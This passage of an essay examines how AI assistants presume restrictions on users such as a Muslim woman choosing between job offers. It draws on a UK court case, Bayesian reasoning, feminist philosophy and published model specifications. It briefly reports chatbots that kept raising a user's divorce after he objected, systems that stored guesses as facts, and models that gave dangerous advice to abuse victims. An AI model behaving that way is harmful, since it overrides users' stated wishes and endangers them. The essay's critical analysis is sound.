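| Year | Victims aged 18–20 whom the unit supported | Marriage visas for people aged 18–20 | Victims as a share of visas |
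|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 44 | 3,065 | 1.4% |
| 2006 | 44 | 3,940 | 1.1% |
| 2007 | 69 | 1,945 | 3.5% |

Lord Wilson thought the comparison hardly worth making, because the unit's cases included marriages that needed no visa and many victims never contact it. He asked whether one should double the number of victims, treble it or multiply it by ten. But even ten times as many would be between 11% and 35% of the visas, so most of the couples would still have married freely.

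Two such couples brought the case. Diego Aguilar Quila, a Chilean, and Amber Aguilar, who is British, had married for love. When the government refused him a visa, she gave up a university place in London and they moved to Chile, then to Ireland. The other couple's parents had arranged their marriage in Pakistan, and both spouses had freely agreed to it. The wife, whom the court called Bibi, could not join her husband in England. Her case is closer to Fatima's, because an official relying on group averages would have picked out a young Pakistani woman in an arranged marriage as a likely victim.

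The UK Supreme Court ruled four to one for the couples, finding that the rule interfered disproportionately with their right to family life. Lord Wilson accepted that the aim was important and that the rule was rationally connected to it. But he called the rule a "sledge-hammer" and said the government had not shown that it went no further than necessary, or that it struck a fair balance between the people it protected and the people it kept apart. The government had no robust evidence of a deterrent effect and had never tried to estimate how many unforced marriages the rule would obstruct.

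Lord Wilson also listed ways the rule might fail the victims themselves. Parents might force a daughter to marry anyway and keep her abroad until she was 21, or choose a husband who already had the right to live in Britain. Lady Hale added that a young woman whose family had forced her to marry would have to stay married longer to sponsor her husband, and might be raped repeatedly during that time. Narrowed advice can similarly fail users who really are restricted.

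Lord Brown dissented. He accepted that most of the couples affected had married freely, but argued that nobody could count forced marriages, because victims put themselves in danger by speaking. He said that demanding conclusive evidence would therefore prevent the government from acting at all. He thought a forced marriage was so much worse than a delay of up to three years that elected politicians, not judges, should decide how many couples could be delayed to prevent one forced marriage. Germany, Austria and the Netherlands had the same age limit, and the British rule allowed exceptions in compassionate circumstances.

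He also had evidence that the rule had helped some people. Karma Nirvana, a charity for victims of forced marriage, reported that young callers to its helpline were relieved to have "breathing space". But Southall Black Sisters, which supports black and Asian women facing abuse, said the rule increased the pressure on victims to stay in abusive situations.

Lord Brown was right that comparing how many people each harm affects isn't enough when one harm is far graver than the other. But weighing the harms still requires some estimate of how many forced marriages the rule prevented, and nobody had one. In Denmark, which had raised its limit to 24, research had not confirmed that forced marriages fell. The UK government (2011) accepted the judgment, and the age limit returned to 18 on 28 November 2011. EIN (2011), an immigration law information service, reported that couples the rule had kept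 apart could ask for a review.

His best argument for a blanket rule was that officials couldn't safely investigate each marriage. Lady Hale agreed that such an inquiry might increase the danger to a reluctant spouse. An assistant has an easier task because it doesn't have to approve or refuse anything, and it can give conditional advice without investigating anyone. The visa rule at least let a reluctant daughter tell her parents that the law would not allow her to bring a husband to Britain yet. Leaving the distant job out of a reply doesn't help Fatima answer a father who objects.

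## What happens when a system doubts a user who says her choice is free?

Suppose Fatima's father doesn't object to the move, and she takes the job near home because she prefers it. She tells the assistant that the choice was her own and asks how to negotiate a later starting date. An assistant that presumes she is restricted may not believe her. It might spend most of its reply on family pressure, suggest that she reopen the other offer and barely mention the starting date. The same presumption that led the assistant to drop the distant job in the earlier examples now leads it to discount the job she chose.

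None of the audits above measured how often models doubt a user who says her choice is free. Whether they should ever do so depends partly on the mathematics of inferring wishes from choices, and partly on how to understand women who seem to accept restrictions on their own lives, which feminist philosophers have long disputed.

### What a choice reveals about a wish

The figures in this example are invented. Before a woman chooses, the system considers it equally likely that she wants the distant job and that she wants the near one. If she is restricted, she always takes the near job. If she is free, she takes it 10% of the time when she wants the distant one (perhaps the rent there is too high) and 90% of the time when she doesn't. Let $r$ be the chance of a restriction that the system presumes. Once she has taken the near job, Bayes' rule gives the chance that she really wanted the distant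 one:

$$P(\text{wanted distant} \mid \text{took near}) = \frac{r + 0.1(1-r)}{[r + 0.1(1-r)] + [r + 0.9(1-r)]} = \frac{0.1 + 0.9r}{1 + r}$$

Suppose the system presumes a 5% chance of restriction. Out of 2,000 such women, 1,050 take the near job, and 145 of those wanted the distant one, so the system puts the chance that a woman who takes the near job wanted the distant one at 14%. If it presumes a 60% chance of restriction, 1,600 take the near job and 640 of those wanted the distant one, which raises the estimate to 40%. The woman has done the same thing in both cases, but the higher presumption of restriction makes the system's estimate almost three times as high.

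If the system starts from a 50% chance that the user wants to leave, her choice can't raise that estimate. Even if the system is certain that she is restricted, the estimate stays at 50%, because a restricted choice is no evidence of her wishes. A reply that treats a hidden wish to leave as likely therefore goes further than even the most pessimistic presumption justifies.

Her choice also strengthens the presumption. Since restricted women always take the near job, taking it raises the estimated chance that she is restricted from 5% to 9.5%, or from 60% to 75%. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect its mistake when a person picks something it thought impossible. If Fatima had taken the distant job, her choice would have shown that a system that was sure she couldn't was wrong. When she freely chooses the near job, the system gets no such evidence, so the error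 is hardest to detect for women whose choices happen to fit the stereotype.

Freedman and colleagues also compared different errors about a person's options. They measured regret, meaning how much worse a robot performs because it learned from the wrong set of options. When the person's best option was in both the real and the assumed set, average regret was 0.04 if the robot assumed too few options and −0.04 if it assumed too many, so assuming too many helped slightly. When each set contained options the other lacked and the person's best option was only in the assumed set, average regret was 2.06. They suggest erring towards a large set and checking it with the person.

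For an assistant, this would mean starting by assuming that both jobs were open. But these averages come from only 24 simulated cases of each kind, with randomly drawn options, and real restrictions aren't random. Assuming too many options also led to an average regret of 0.23 when the person's best option was out of reach. That resembles a system assuming a woman is happy at home when she wanted to leave and couldn't. Checking with the person seems to be the better part of the advice, but it only helps if the system gives her answer some weight.

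### How much weight her statement should get

Suppose that 80% of free women who took the near job would say that the choice was their own. Suppose that 20% of restricted women would say so too, for instance because a relative reads their messages. The statement is then four times as likely to come from a free woman, so it divides the odds of a restriction by four. (This assumes that what a woman says depends only on whether she is restricted.)

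| | System presumes 5% | System presumes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, after she takes the near job | 9.5% | 75% |
| Restricted, after she says the choice was free | 2.6% | 43% |
| Wanted the distant job, after she takes the near one | 14% | 40% |
| Wanted the distant job, after she says the choice was free | 11% | 27% |

Her statement does a lot of work even for the suspicious system, but it can't undo a presumption that was far too high.

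The system could also assume that a restricted woman would say the same thing as often as a free one. Her statement would then leave the 75% unchanged. If the system treated everything else she wrote the same way, it would attribute "my parents were happy either way" to loyalty and "I wanted this" to fear, and it would accept what she said only if she complained.

### Wishes that adapt to a lack of options

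Still, there is a serious reason not to take every stated preference at face value. A woman may stay near home without ever having considered that she could leave.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a lack of options has shaped it. Jon Elster's model is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster thought such preferences suspect because they come from an unconscious process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes this process as working "behind the back" of the person.

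Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, extends the idea to women who never wanted what they lacked. Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln, earned less than the men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion, but didn't regard this as wrong. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until they learned from a government programme that things could be different. Nussbaum also cites a survey that the economist Amartya Sen often used. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, 45.6% of widowers in an area near Calcutta described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be worse fed and in worse health.

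If an assistant had asked those widows how they were and believed their answers, it would have offered no help. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the same problem for AI in general: a system that follows the preferences people reveal in their behaviour may be acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while using such systems. If assistants spent years steering women towards jobs near home, the women might come to prefer those jobs, and a developer could cite their satisfaction as proof that the advice was good.

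One common remedy is to ask what a person would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Nussbaum argues that this doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as thinking clearly. A woman who is frightened, or who has learned to think she is worth little, is presumably not thinking clearly, but anyone who says so already holds a view about how people ought to live. An assistant that tried to work out Fatima's "informed" preference could easily attribute its own values to her.

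Nussbaum also thinks Elster condemns too many cases of people adapting their wishes to their circumstances. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks she was right to give that up. She considers adapting harmful when people stop wanting things they have a right to, such as safety from violence or equal pay. By that standard, Fatima's wish to live near her parents isn't suspect just because her circumstances shaped it. Nussbaum is also asking which preferences should guide a country's basic political principles, a very different question from whether an adviser should believe one woman about one job. Even in politics, she wants governments to give people real opportunities without forcing them to use them, and holds that what people want always carries some weight.

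Adaptive preferences don't support the suspicion that Fatima secretly wants to leave, because a woman whose wishes have adapted to her restrictions really does want to stay. The more common adaptation is, the less likely a hidden wish becomes. Suppose a system presumes a 60% chance that Fatima is restricted. If 50% of restricted women still want the distant job, the system should put the chance that she wanted to leave at 40%. If only 20% do, the chance drops to about 18%.

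### Prisoners and dupes

The philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) names both suspicions in *Minds of Their Own*, which argues that Western discussions of "other" women tend to imagine one of two figures. The prisoner of patriarchy follows her culture's rules entirely against her will, and would live as a Western observer does if she could. The dupe of patriarchy has absorbed those rules so completely that she has no critical thoughts of her own. An assistant that used both images could dismiss whatever Fatima wrote about staying. If it suspected that she secretly wanted to leave, it would be treating her as a prisoner, and if she convinced it that she wanted to stay, it could still treat her as a dupe.

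Narayan draws on what women say about veiling in the Pirzadi community, a Sufi group in India whose women live in relative seclusion. They complain that the burqa is stifling in hot weather, that they trip into drains and that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education, and call themselves "frogs in a well". But many also value the burqa as part of who they are, and some find it useful because they can go out without changing their old clothes, or slip off to the cinema when their husbands think they are at the bazaar. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, notes another reason they veil, which is that they depend on income from a shrine whose appeal rests partly on the women's visible purity.

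Narayan describes such decisions as choosing a bundle, in which a woman wants some parts, dislikes others and can't separate them. The job near home might be such a bundle for Fatima, with lower pay and nosy relatives but also her parents' company. Her grumbling about the relatives doesn't show that someone forced her to stay.

Narayan therefore proposes a "thin" test of autonomy. A choice counts as a person's own, even under strong social pressure, if she is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody has literally coerced her.

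Narayan's test may count too many choices as free. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a much-discussed character, the Deferential Wife, who willingly moves to a new city for her husband's career and treats her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She passes the test, yet many feminists think something is wrong with her ability to choose for herself. The entry objects that thin accounts overlook the complex effects of oppressive norms.

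That is a fair objection to the thin test as a full theory of autonomy. But Narayan mainly meant the test to limit state coercion, such as laws that forbid veiling, and she supports giving women more education, jobs and legal protection. The entry accepts that a thin test may suit questions about paternalism. An assistant can't enforce its doubts, so they do less damage than a ban would. It also knows far less about the woman than her friends do, and it can tell the Deferential Wife about jobs she could take in the new city without first deciding whether she is autonomous.

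### Mistaking a hard choice for a bad preference

Serene Khader accepts that adaptive preferences exist and that public institutions should sometimes try to change them, working with the women concerned to determine what would make their lives better. But Khader worries that outsiders too easily find such preferences where there are none. A review of Khader's 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out three typical mistakes.

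- An observer may take a choice for a deep preference when the person is making the best of bad circumstances. If Fatima stays because rent in the other city would eat up the extra pay, it would be wrong to conclude that she lacks ambition.
- An observer may overlook a trade-off. A woman who risks HIV infection rather than refuse her husband may be protecting her income and her physical safety, not failing to value her health.
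- An observer may confuse a different way of living well with a deprived one, for example by treating life close to one's parents as a failure to become independent.

The reviewer found these mistakes illuminating but thought the HIV example was odd, because the woman may be choosing the less immediate of two dangers to her safety. That seems right, and her decision is just as reasonable on that reading.

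A system that wrongly doubts a user's judgment can hurt her. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader describes a teenage girl who accepts her parents' choice of husband because girls who finish school can't find decent work, while marriage offers some security. She may dream of a career and still judge that holding out for one is too risky. An adviser who assumed she couldn't think for herself would have little reason to ask why she was leaving school, and might urge her to aim higher when the problem was a lack of jobs or violence in the classroom. Khader argues that the option of marriage should be removed only if a realistic alternative replaces it and the girl can see that it does.

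Critics answer that feminists end up defending an unjust order if they must defer to people who have every incentive to accept that order. Khader replies that a person can condemn the conditions without denying authority to the people who live under them. It is wrong that the girl has no better option, even if she chose carefully.

The review contains two stronger objections. Khader argues that treating women with adaptive preferences as lacking autonomy would be disrespectful and ineffective, but the reviewer objects that this doesn't prove they have autonomy. The reviewer also suggests that such preferences can harm other people by reinforcing oppression. If every daughter stays near home, it becomes harder for the next one to leave.

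The objection about other daughters matters for a government or a campaign, but it is a poor reason for an assistant to doubt Fatima, who asked for help with her own job and didn't volunteer to change a social norm. Khader's article on relational autonomy gives even campaigners a practical reason to listen to women who resist a reform. These women are often right about what they would lose, and outsiders have difficulty seeing those losses.

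### The wish to save Muslim women

Some of the pressure to doubt women like Fatima comes from a wish to rescue them. In *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002), Lila Abu-Lughod, an anthropologist who had worked in Egypt for more than 20 years, traces that wish through the American war in Afghanistan. Laura Bush, then First Lady, described the war as a fight for the rights and dignity of women. Abu-Lughod compares this with a collection that Christian missionaries published after a 1906 conference in Cairo. Its introduction stated that Muslim women "will never cry for themselves" because of centuries of oppression, so the missionaries would have to speak for them. On that premise, a Muslim woman's silence proves that she needs help, and nothing she says about being content could show otherwise.

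Abu-Lughod objects to inferring a lack of agency from a sign such as the veil, though she doesn't deny that the Taliban oppressed women. In the Egyptian Bedouin community she studied, women decided for themselves which men they should veil in front of. She adds that saving someone from one situation also means saving her *to* another, which the rescuer usually assumes will be better. When a television journalist asked her what Muslim women believe, she asked whether the questions would make sense with "Christian" or "Jewish" in place of "Muslim". A developer could use the same check on an assistant's replies. If a paragraph about family permission would look absurd in a reply to a Christian woman who had written the same message, it probably doesn't belong in the reply to Fatima.

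Leti Volpp argues in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism* that assuming minority women are victims of their cultures hides the other forces that affect their lives. If Fatima did feel unable to move, the cause might be rent or a visa.

The best reply is that respect for difference can leave women without allies. Afiya Zia, who wrote a book on women's politics in Pakistan, asks whether Muslim women should be exempt from feminist efforts to free women from patriarchy, including from Islamic laws and customs as people practise them today. Some Muslim women want to be free of those laws, and an adviser that never mentioned a way out for fear of seeming colonial would fail them.

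Abu-Lughod accepts much of this. She praises the Revolutionary Association of the Women of Afghanistan (RAWA) for documenting abuse and running clinics and schools, and rejects the relativist view that other people's cultures are nobody else's business. She wants outsiders to support people already working for change in their own communities, but those people disagree with each other. At talks in Bonn in 2001 on rebuilding Afghanistan, RAWA rejected any compromise with Islamic government, while most of the women activists, by one report, thought that reform had to start from Islam. If a system has only the information that a user is an Afghan woman, it can't predict which of these she would want.

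One of Abu-Lughod's arguments is weaker. She writes that no woman she knows in Egypt has ever expressed envy of American women. That may well be true, but a woman can want a job in another city without envying Americans.

### When disbelief becomes an injustice

The missionaries' premise makes likely what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to give her less credibility than she deserves. Fricker (2007) describes it as a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower". *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which quotes this phrase, explains that the listener believes her less because of the category she belongs to, regardless of whether her account is coherent, plausible or consistent with other evidence.

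Some writers have applied the idea to language models, though mostly to problems other than disbelieving users. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies it to models that mistranslate or downrank contributions in less dominant languages. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) argues that models can memorise prejudiced accounts and amplify them, and cites a test in which GPT-3.5 wrote false stories on request. That test shows that a model will repeat a prejudice when asked, but it doesn't show that the model disbelieves its users.

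Fatima's case is closer to Fricker's original one, and the earlier figures help to show where the injustice could enter. In the invented rates from the discussion of averages, 10% of women in Fatima's group are restricted, compared with 2% of other women. If Fatima and Emma both take the near job and say they chose it freely, a system that knows these rates and gives both statements the same weight should be 95% sure that Fatima is free and 99% sure that Emma is. It gives Fatima slightly less credit because of the rates, not prejudice, and being 95% sure that she is free gives it no basis for arguing with her.

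Prejudice could lower that figure in two ways. If the system exaggerated the rate for her group to 60%, it would put the chance that she was free at only 57%. If it had the rate right but ignored her statement because Muslim women "would say that", it would put the chance at 82%, the same as if she had said nothing. In both cases, it would give her statement less weight than the evidence supports because of who she is. Developers can test for this by checking whether changing the user's name changes the advice even after she has said she is free.

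Doubting a user is sometimes fair. If Fatima wrote last week that her father had threatened her, and writes today that nobody would stop her, the assistant has good reason to ask what has changed. It would have the same reason if Emma had written both messages. The assistant also does not wrong Fatima by correcting a mistake about the law, or by asking a question that it would ask anyone in her position.

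Whether it is reasonable to doubt her also depends on what she is claiming. "Nobody would stop me" is partly a claim about other people, and she could be mistaken about her father. "I want to stay" is about herself, and she knows far more about that than the system does. Someone who worries about adaptive preferences can believe her completely and still ask whether she has had a fair chance to want something else. An assistant could address that concern by dealing with the starting date first and then mentioning that some firms let people move to another office later. But if it tells her that she doesn't really want the job she chose, and it would not have said the same to Emma, it does her the injustice that Fricker describes.

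## How can a system work from what users state, and when is that not enough?

When a message contains only a name and two job offers, the assistant has to reply without knowing whether the user is restricted. It can give every user who sends such a message the same first reply, then base the next one on the user's answers. The procedure below is a new proposal that combines conditional advice with developers' published rules. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

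1. Answer the question with the full option set.
2. Add conditional advice in words that would suit any user.
3. Ask a neutral question if the answer would change the advice and the stakes justify asking. Ask it of every user who has stated the same circumstances, whatever their name or religion.
4. Record what the user says as a statement, never as a trait that the system has inferred.
5. If the user corrects the system, let the correction stand.

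The answer comes before the question, so a user who can't or won't reply has already had the comparison she asked for.

### A new reply to Fatima

Following the first three steps, a reply to Fatima's original message about her two job offers might read:

> I'd start by comparing what each job would leave you after rent and travel, because these can cancel out higher pay in another city. Then I'd compare the work itself and where each job could lead in three years. Before you decide, you could ask the distant employer for help with moving and the near one for more money. If someone might react badly enough to put you at risk, it would be safer to plan where you would stay and who could help before you tell them. Is there anything that would make either job hard for you to take?

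Emma would get the same text. The second paragraph is only two sentences long and could apply to a violent father, a jealous boyfriend or an ex-husband. By the invented figures given earlier, such a warning is worth adding if it applies to more than about one user in sixty.

Fatima could answer the closing question by mentioning a visa, a sick parent or a bad back as easily as a family's prohibition. Asking "Would your family let you move?" would cover fewer possible obstacles and show her what the assistant had guessed about her.

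Whether a question is worth asking depends on the harm that remains after the conditional advice. In the severe version of the earlier example, where a tenth of users were restricted and ignoring the restriction caused each of them a loss of 200, the warning left an average loss of 2.0 per user from the restriction itself. Suppose that half of the restricted users answer the question honestly and that the next reply prevents the rest of their loss. The question then reduces the average loss by 1.0, so it is worth asking even if the effort of answering is equivalent to a loss of 0.2 for every user. In the milder version, the reduction is only 0.1, which is less than that effort, so the assistant should leave the question out. These estimates are optimistic, because models have often given dangerous advice even when told about an abusive partner.

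### After she answers

Suppose Fatima answers that her father has threatened to hurt her if she moves. The next reply could be:

> I'm sorry. If you are in danger now, the emergency services are the people to call. Otherwise, it's safer to keep the offer to yourself for now and not ask for his permission. If he might see this phone, it's safer to use one he can't reach and to avoid sudden changes he would notice, such as new passwords. You don't have to give up the distant job. You could ask for more time to decide without giving a reason. An organisation that supports people facing family violence can help you plan how to leave and think about whether staying nearby would be any safer. If it is safe to tell me which country you are in, I can look for one.

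This reply puts her safety first and still discusses the job. It also treats staying near home as a possible danger. It doesn't mention Islam, because she described one man's threat, not a religious rule.

Now suppose she answers that nobody would stop her, that the distant job pays 600 more a month after tax, and that rent there is 450 higher. The assistant should drop the subject of other people's reactions:

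> You would be about 150 a month better off in the other city, before moving costs. That is a small gain, so I'd choose based on the work itself. Which job would you want if they paid the same?

Reminding her at this point that families can find such moves difficult would repeat the presumption she has just corrected.

### What the system should keep

When a system saves a guess about a user as fact, the guess can persist into later conversations. Infobae's *ChatGPT crea el 96% de los perfiles psicológicos que guarda* (2026) describes an example from Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT memories, in which a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana, which the user had never said. That guess is harmless and probably right. But a system that saves guesses this way could also record that a user is a devout Muslim because they asked about fasting hours,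 then add in a later conversation that their family is strict.

| What Fatima writes | What the system could record | What it should not record |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody would stop me from moving." | On this date, she said that nobody would stop her from moving. | She has a liberal family. |
| "I'm fasting this month." | On this date, she said that she was fasting. | Her religion limits where she can work. |
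| "My father has threatened me." | Nothing, unless she agrees to it. | She comes from a controlling culture. |

A record's date matters because circumstances change. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes someone who tells a chatbot about training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and keeps getting meal plans for a runner. A record should also show whom it concerns. A parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms may later get productivity advice as if the parent had ADHD.

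The last row of the table is the hardest case. If the assistant keeps no record of the threat, it may give Fatima reckless advice next week, but if it does keep one, her father may find it. She can best judge which risk is worse, so the assistant should ask her.

Even when a user's statement is accurate, a system can keep bringing it up in later conversations where it isn't relevant. To stop a chatbot from including his wife in his travel plans, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told it that they had separated. According to Hindustan Times, the chatbot then attributed his full schedule and a bad day at work to the divorce, and it kept raising the subject after he objected. If Fatima mentions her father's threat once, the system shouldn't bring it up whenever she asks for help with a spreadsheet.

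Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example, published by OpenAI, of how to limit the effect of a standing fact. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he orders a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check once and then place the order if he confirms. When he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. Similarly, a statement that Fatima's father forbids her to move is relevant to a job in another city but not to a question about her cousin's wedding.

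A user's correction may not change a system's advice, even if the system saves it. In experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, stereotyped topics could influence the model more than what users had said about themselves. This stopped when the researchers steered the model's internal representation of the user towards the stated identity. Developers therefore need to check that a correction changes the advice as well as the saved record.

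### Showing users what a system assumes

Users could correct a model's guesses about them more easily if they could see those guesses. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a small open model's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and income level, and built a dashboard that displayed them beside the chat as it went on. Users could also change a guess and see how the answers changed. In a small study, participants liked seeing the guesses and felt more in control, and some discovered biased behaviour through the dashboard.

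As Neplenbroek and colleagues point out, Chen and colleagues trained the probes on conversations from a language model they had told to imitate users with certain traits. The model relied largely on stereotypes, so nobody can tell how much of the probes' accuracy depended on them. The dashboard also displayed users' presumed identities without showing what restrictions the system presumed they faced. Fatima could see that the system had classified her as a woman with a degree and still not know whether it presumed she needed her father's consent.

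Commercial assistants now have a simpler version, a page of text about the user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a profile, introduced by OpenAI in June 2026, that ChatGPT writes and updates from past conversations. Users can choose "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again" for each entry. On OpenAI's test of whether memories are up to date, the success rate rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year, so about a quarter of answers still failed. Claude also keeps a background profile that users can edit or delete, according to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families.

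*FORGETMENOT* found that such pages don't always show everything a system remembers. And if the model makes a new guess from the name Fatima in each conversation, that guess wouldn't appear on the page for the user to correct.

It would help more if the assistant stated its assumptions in the reply itself when they affect the advice. Fatima could correct a line such as "I've assumed that you could live in either city" without opening the settings. She would also be more likely to notice an assumption that narrows her options. If the assistant had to write "I've assumed that you need your family's permission", she would see at once what was wrong with the reply.

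### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values on which OpenAI based the new text, including "faithfulness to human intent" and "human agency".

OpenAI's Spec describes a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants as "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", a description that fits the reply that doubted Fatima's choice. The model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. An assistant that follows this can tell Fatima that the distant job pays more, but it can't turn her question about a starting date into one about leaving home.

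Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example about job offers in which the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. If this much openness is required for a wish the user has stated, it would be odd to demand less for a restriction she never mentioned.

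In another example, a user orders chicken pad thai without telling the model about any allergy, but the model can see an old email in which the user told a restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the email neutrally and ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or pass it on without asking. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the example odd because pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts, so someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases.

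When a user has mentioned an allergy, the model can cite that statement when it asks about it. Fatima's case is harder because the model can cite only her name. It would have to write, "I noticed that your name is Fatima. Do you need permission to move?" This is insulting because her name is at best very weak evidence that she needs permission. A model that can't politely state its reason for a question should either ask everyone or not ask.

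OpenAI also rules out tailoring answers without telling the user. A user who once called himself a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless he asks for a partisan view. Clubic quotes a broader standard from the Spec, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalization. Fatima sees only one reply, so she can't check whether her name changed it, but OpenAI can send the same request without her name and compare the options offered.

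Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains few fixed rules and mostly describes "the factors and priorities that we want Claude to weigh". These include respecting people's right to make decisions about their own lives and caring about their long-term well-being. Anthropic also warns Claude not to assume a user's age from inconclusive clues, and the reason for that warning applies equally to guesses about who controls a user's life.

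Judgment lets Claude respond to dangers that the rules don't cover. But it is harder for an auditor to test whether a system has weighed autonomy against well-being correctly than to test whether it asks every user with two job offers the same question. A developer can combine the two approaches by leaving the wording to the model's judgment and setting a rule that the model must not remove an option because of a user's identity alone.

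Neither document is evidence of what the models do. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, stresses that the Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Training models to ask

The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Models have tended to ask too few. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that this is partly because of how developers collect human ratings. Raters usually compare single replies, so they prefer a complete answer to a question, even if the question would have led to a much better answer one turn later. Zhang, Knox and Choi instead had raters judge replies by how the conversation went over the next turns, and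 models trained on those ratings got better at deciding when to ask.

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri and colleagues (2024) had a model practise asking simulated users questions. Each simulated user had a hidden profile, and another model that could see the profile wrote an ideal answer. The researchers trained the first model on the questions that made this ideal answer more probable. After two rounds, a judge model preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

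The method has a risk for users like Fatima because it rewards any question that helps recover the hidden profile. If the simulated Muslim women in the training data mostly have strict fathers, the model can reach the ideal answer fastest by asking about religion and inferring the rest. A developer could reduce this risk by varying restrictions independently of identity in the simulated users, so that asking about identity doesn't help the model infer them.

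Questions also take effort to answer, and too many are tiresome, but a good one can save time overall. In *CollabLLM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to maximise the value of the whole conversation instead of the next reply, which led it to ask more questions. In an experiment where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, compared with the untrained model. However, writing a document is different from deciding whether to leave home, and none of these three works measured presumed restrictions.

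### Asking everyone, or asking by profile

If the assistant asks about danger only when users belong to groups where restrictions are common, it spares most users the question but misses restricted users outside those groups. In the earlier invented figures, a tenth of all users belong to such a group, and restrictions affect 10% of its members and 2% of other users. Among 1,000 users, the assistant would ask the 100 members, 10 of whom are restricted, and miss 18 restricted users among the other 900.

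| | Ask only the group | Ask everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Users who get the question | 100 | 1,000 |
| Restricted users who get it | 10 | 28 |
| Restricted users who don't | 18 | 0 |
| Questions per restricted user reached | 10 | 36 |

Asking only users who fit a profile finds more people in danger per question, but it misses nearly two thirds of those in danger, even if the system never mistakes anyone's group. This efficiency matters much less when the question is one line at the end of a reply than when it takes up a nurse's time.

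Doctors face the same choice about when to ask women about violence by a partner. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors, recommends asking women of reproductive age even if they show no signs of abuse. In its 2013 guidelines, the World Health Organization advised against asking all women. It recommends asking when a woman has injuries or symptoms that violence might explain, and only where staff are trained, can speak to her in private and can refer her to help. Neither body bases the decision to ask on a woman's religion or nationality.

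O'Doherty and colleagues (2015) combined the results of trials of screening for violence in a Cochrane systematic review. In eight trials with 10,074 women, screening roughly tripled the odds that health workers identified a victim. But the reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced violence or improved women's health.

Klevens and colleagues (2012) compared asking women about partner violence with only giving them information about services. They randomly assigned 2,708 women at clinics in the Chicago area to three groups. A computer asked the first group about partner violence and gave a list of local services to those who reported it. The second group got a list without any questions, and the third got neither. A year later, the three groups reported about the same quality of life.

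The trial is also evidence against the procedure, because the list given to everyone resembles conditional advice and did no measurable good. The earlier assumption that conditional advice prevents nine tenths of the harm therefore looks very optimistic if the advice is only a list of telephone numbers. But most of the women in the trial weren't in danger, so the group averages could hide a benefit to a few. They also hadn't come to the clinic to plan a move, whereas Fatima has to decide this week, and a warning not to ask a violent father for permission could change what she does tonight.

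The trials support asking only when the system can do something useful with the answer. If it would give a user who reports a threat the same telephone number it gives everyone, it should give the number without asking. None of the trials tested choosing whom to ask by religion, so they don't support doing that.

### Users who can't or don't disclose

Asking a question helps only if the user can answer it. A woman whose father reads her messages may write that everything is fine, so inviting her to say more won't help. The conditional advice in the first reply has to be enough for her, so it must include a first step she can use.

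Shared accounts make this worse. As Hindustan Times describes, one person may use a chatbot to polish a CV, and the chatbot may then mention a job search to someone else on the same account. If Fatima shares an account with her father, a question like "How is the plan to move going?" could reveal the plan to him and put her in danger. The assistant shouldn't mention a threat she has told it about, or the plan connected with it, unless she brings up the subject first. OpenAI's privacy rules call for similar restraint. In another example that Clubic describes, a user who has confided that she is pregnant asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model should mention only dietary restrictions.

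A shared account also complicates the rule that a correction should stand, because someone other than Fatima may have written it. Under OpenAI's rule, a user's later instruction overrides an earlier one, but thezvi argues that users should be able to give instructions that are harder to override. His example is a user who wants help resisting sweets. Fatima could use a similar instruction to stop the assistant from ever discussing her plans in that account, even if someone using it later asks. The instruction could also block her if she forgot about it, and it might make her father suspicious.

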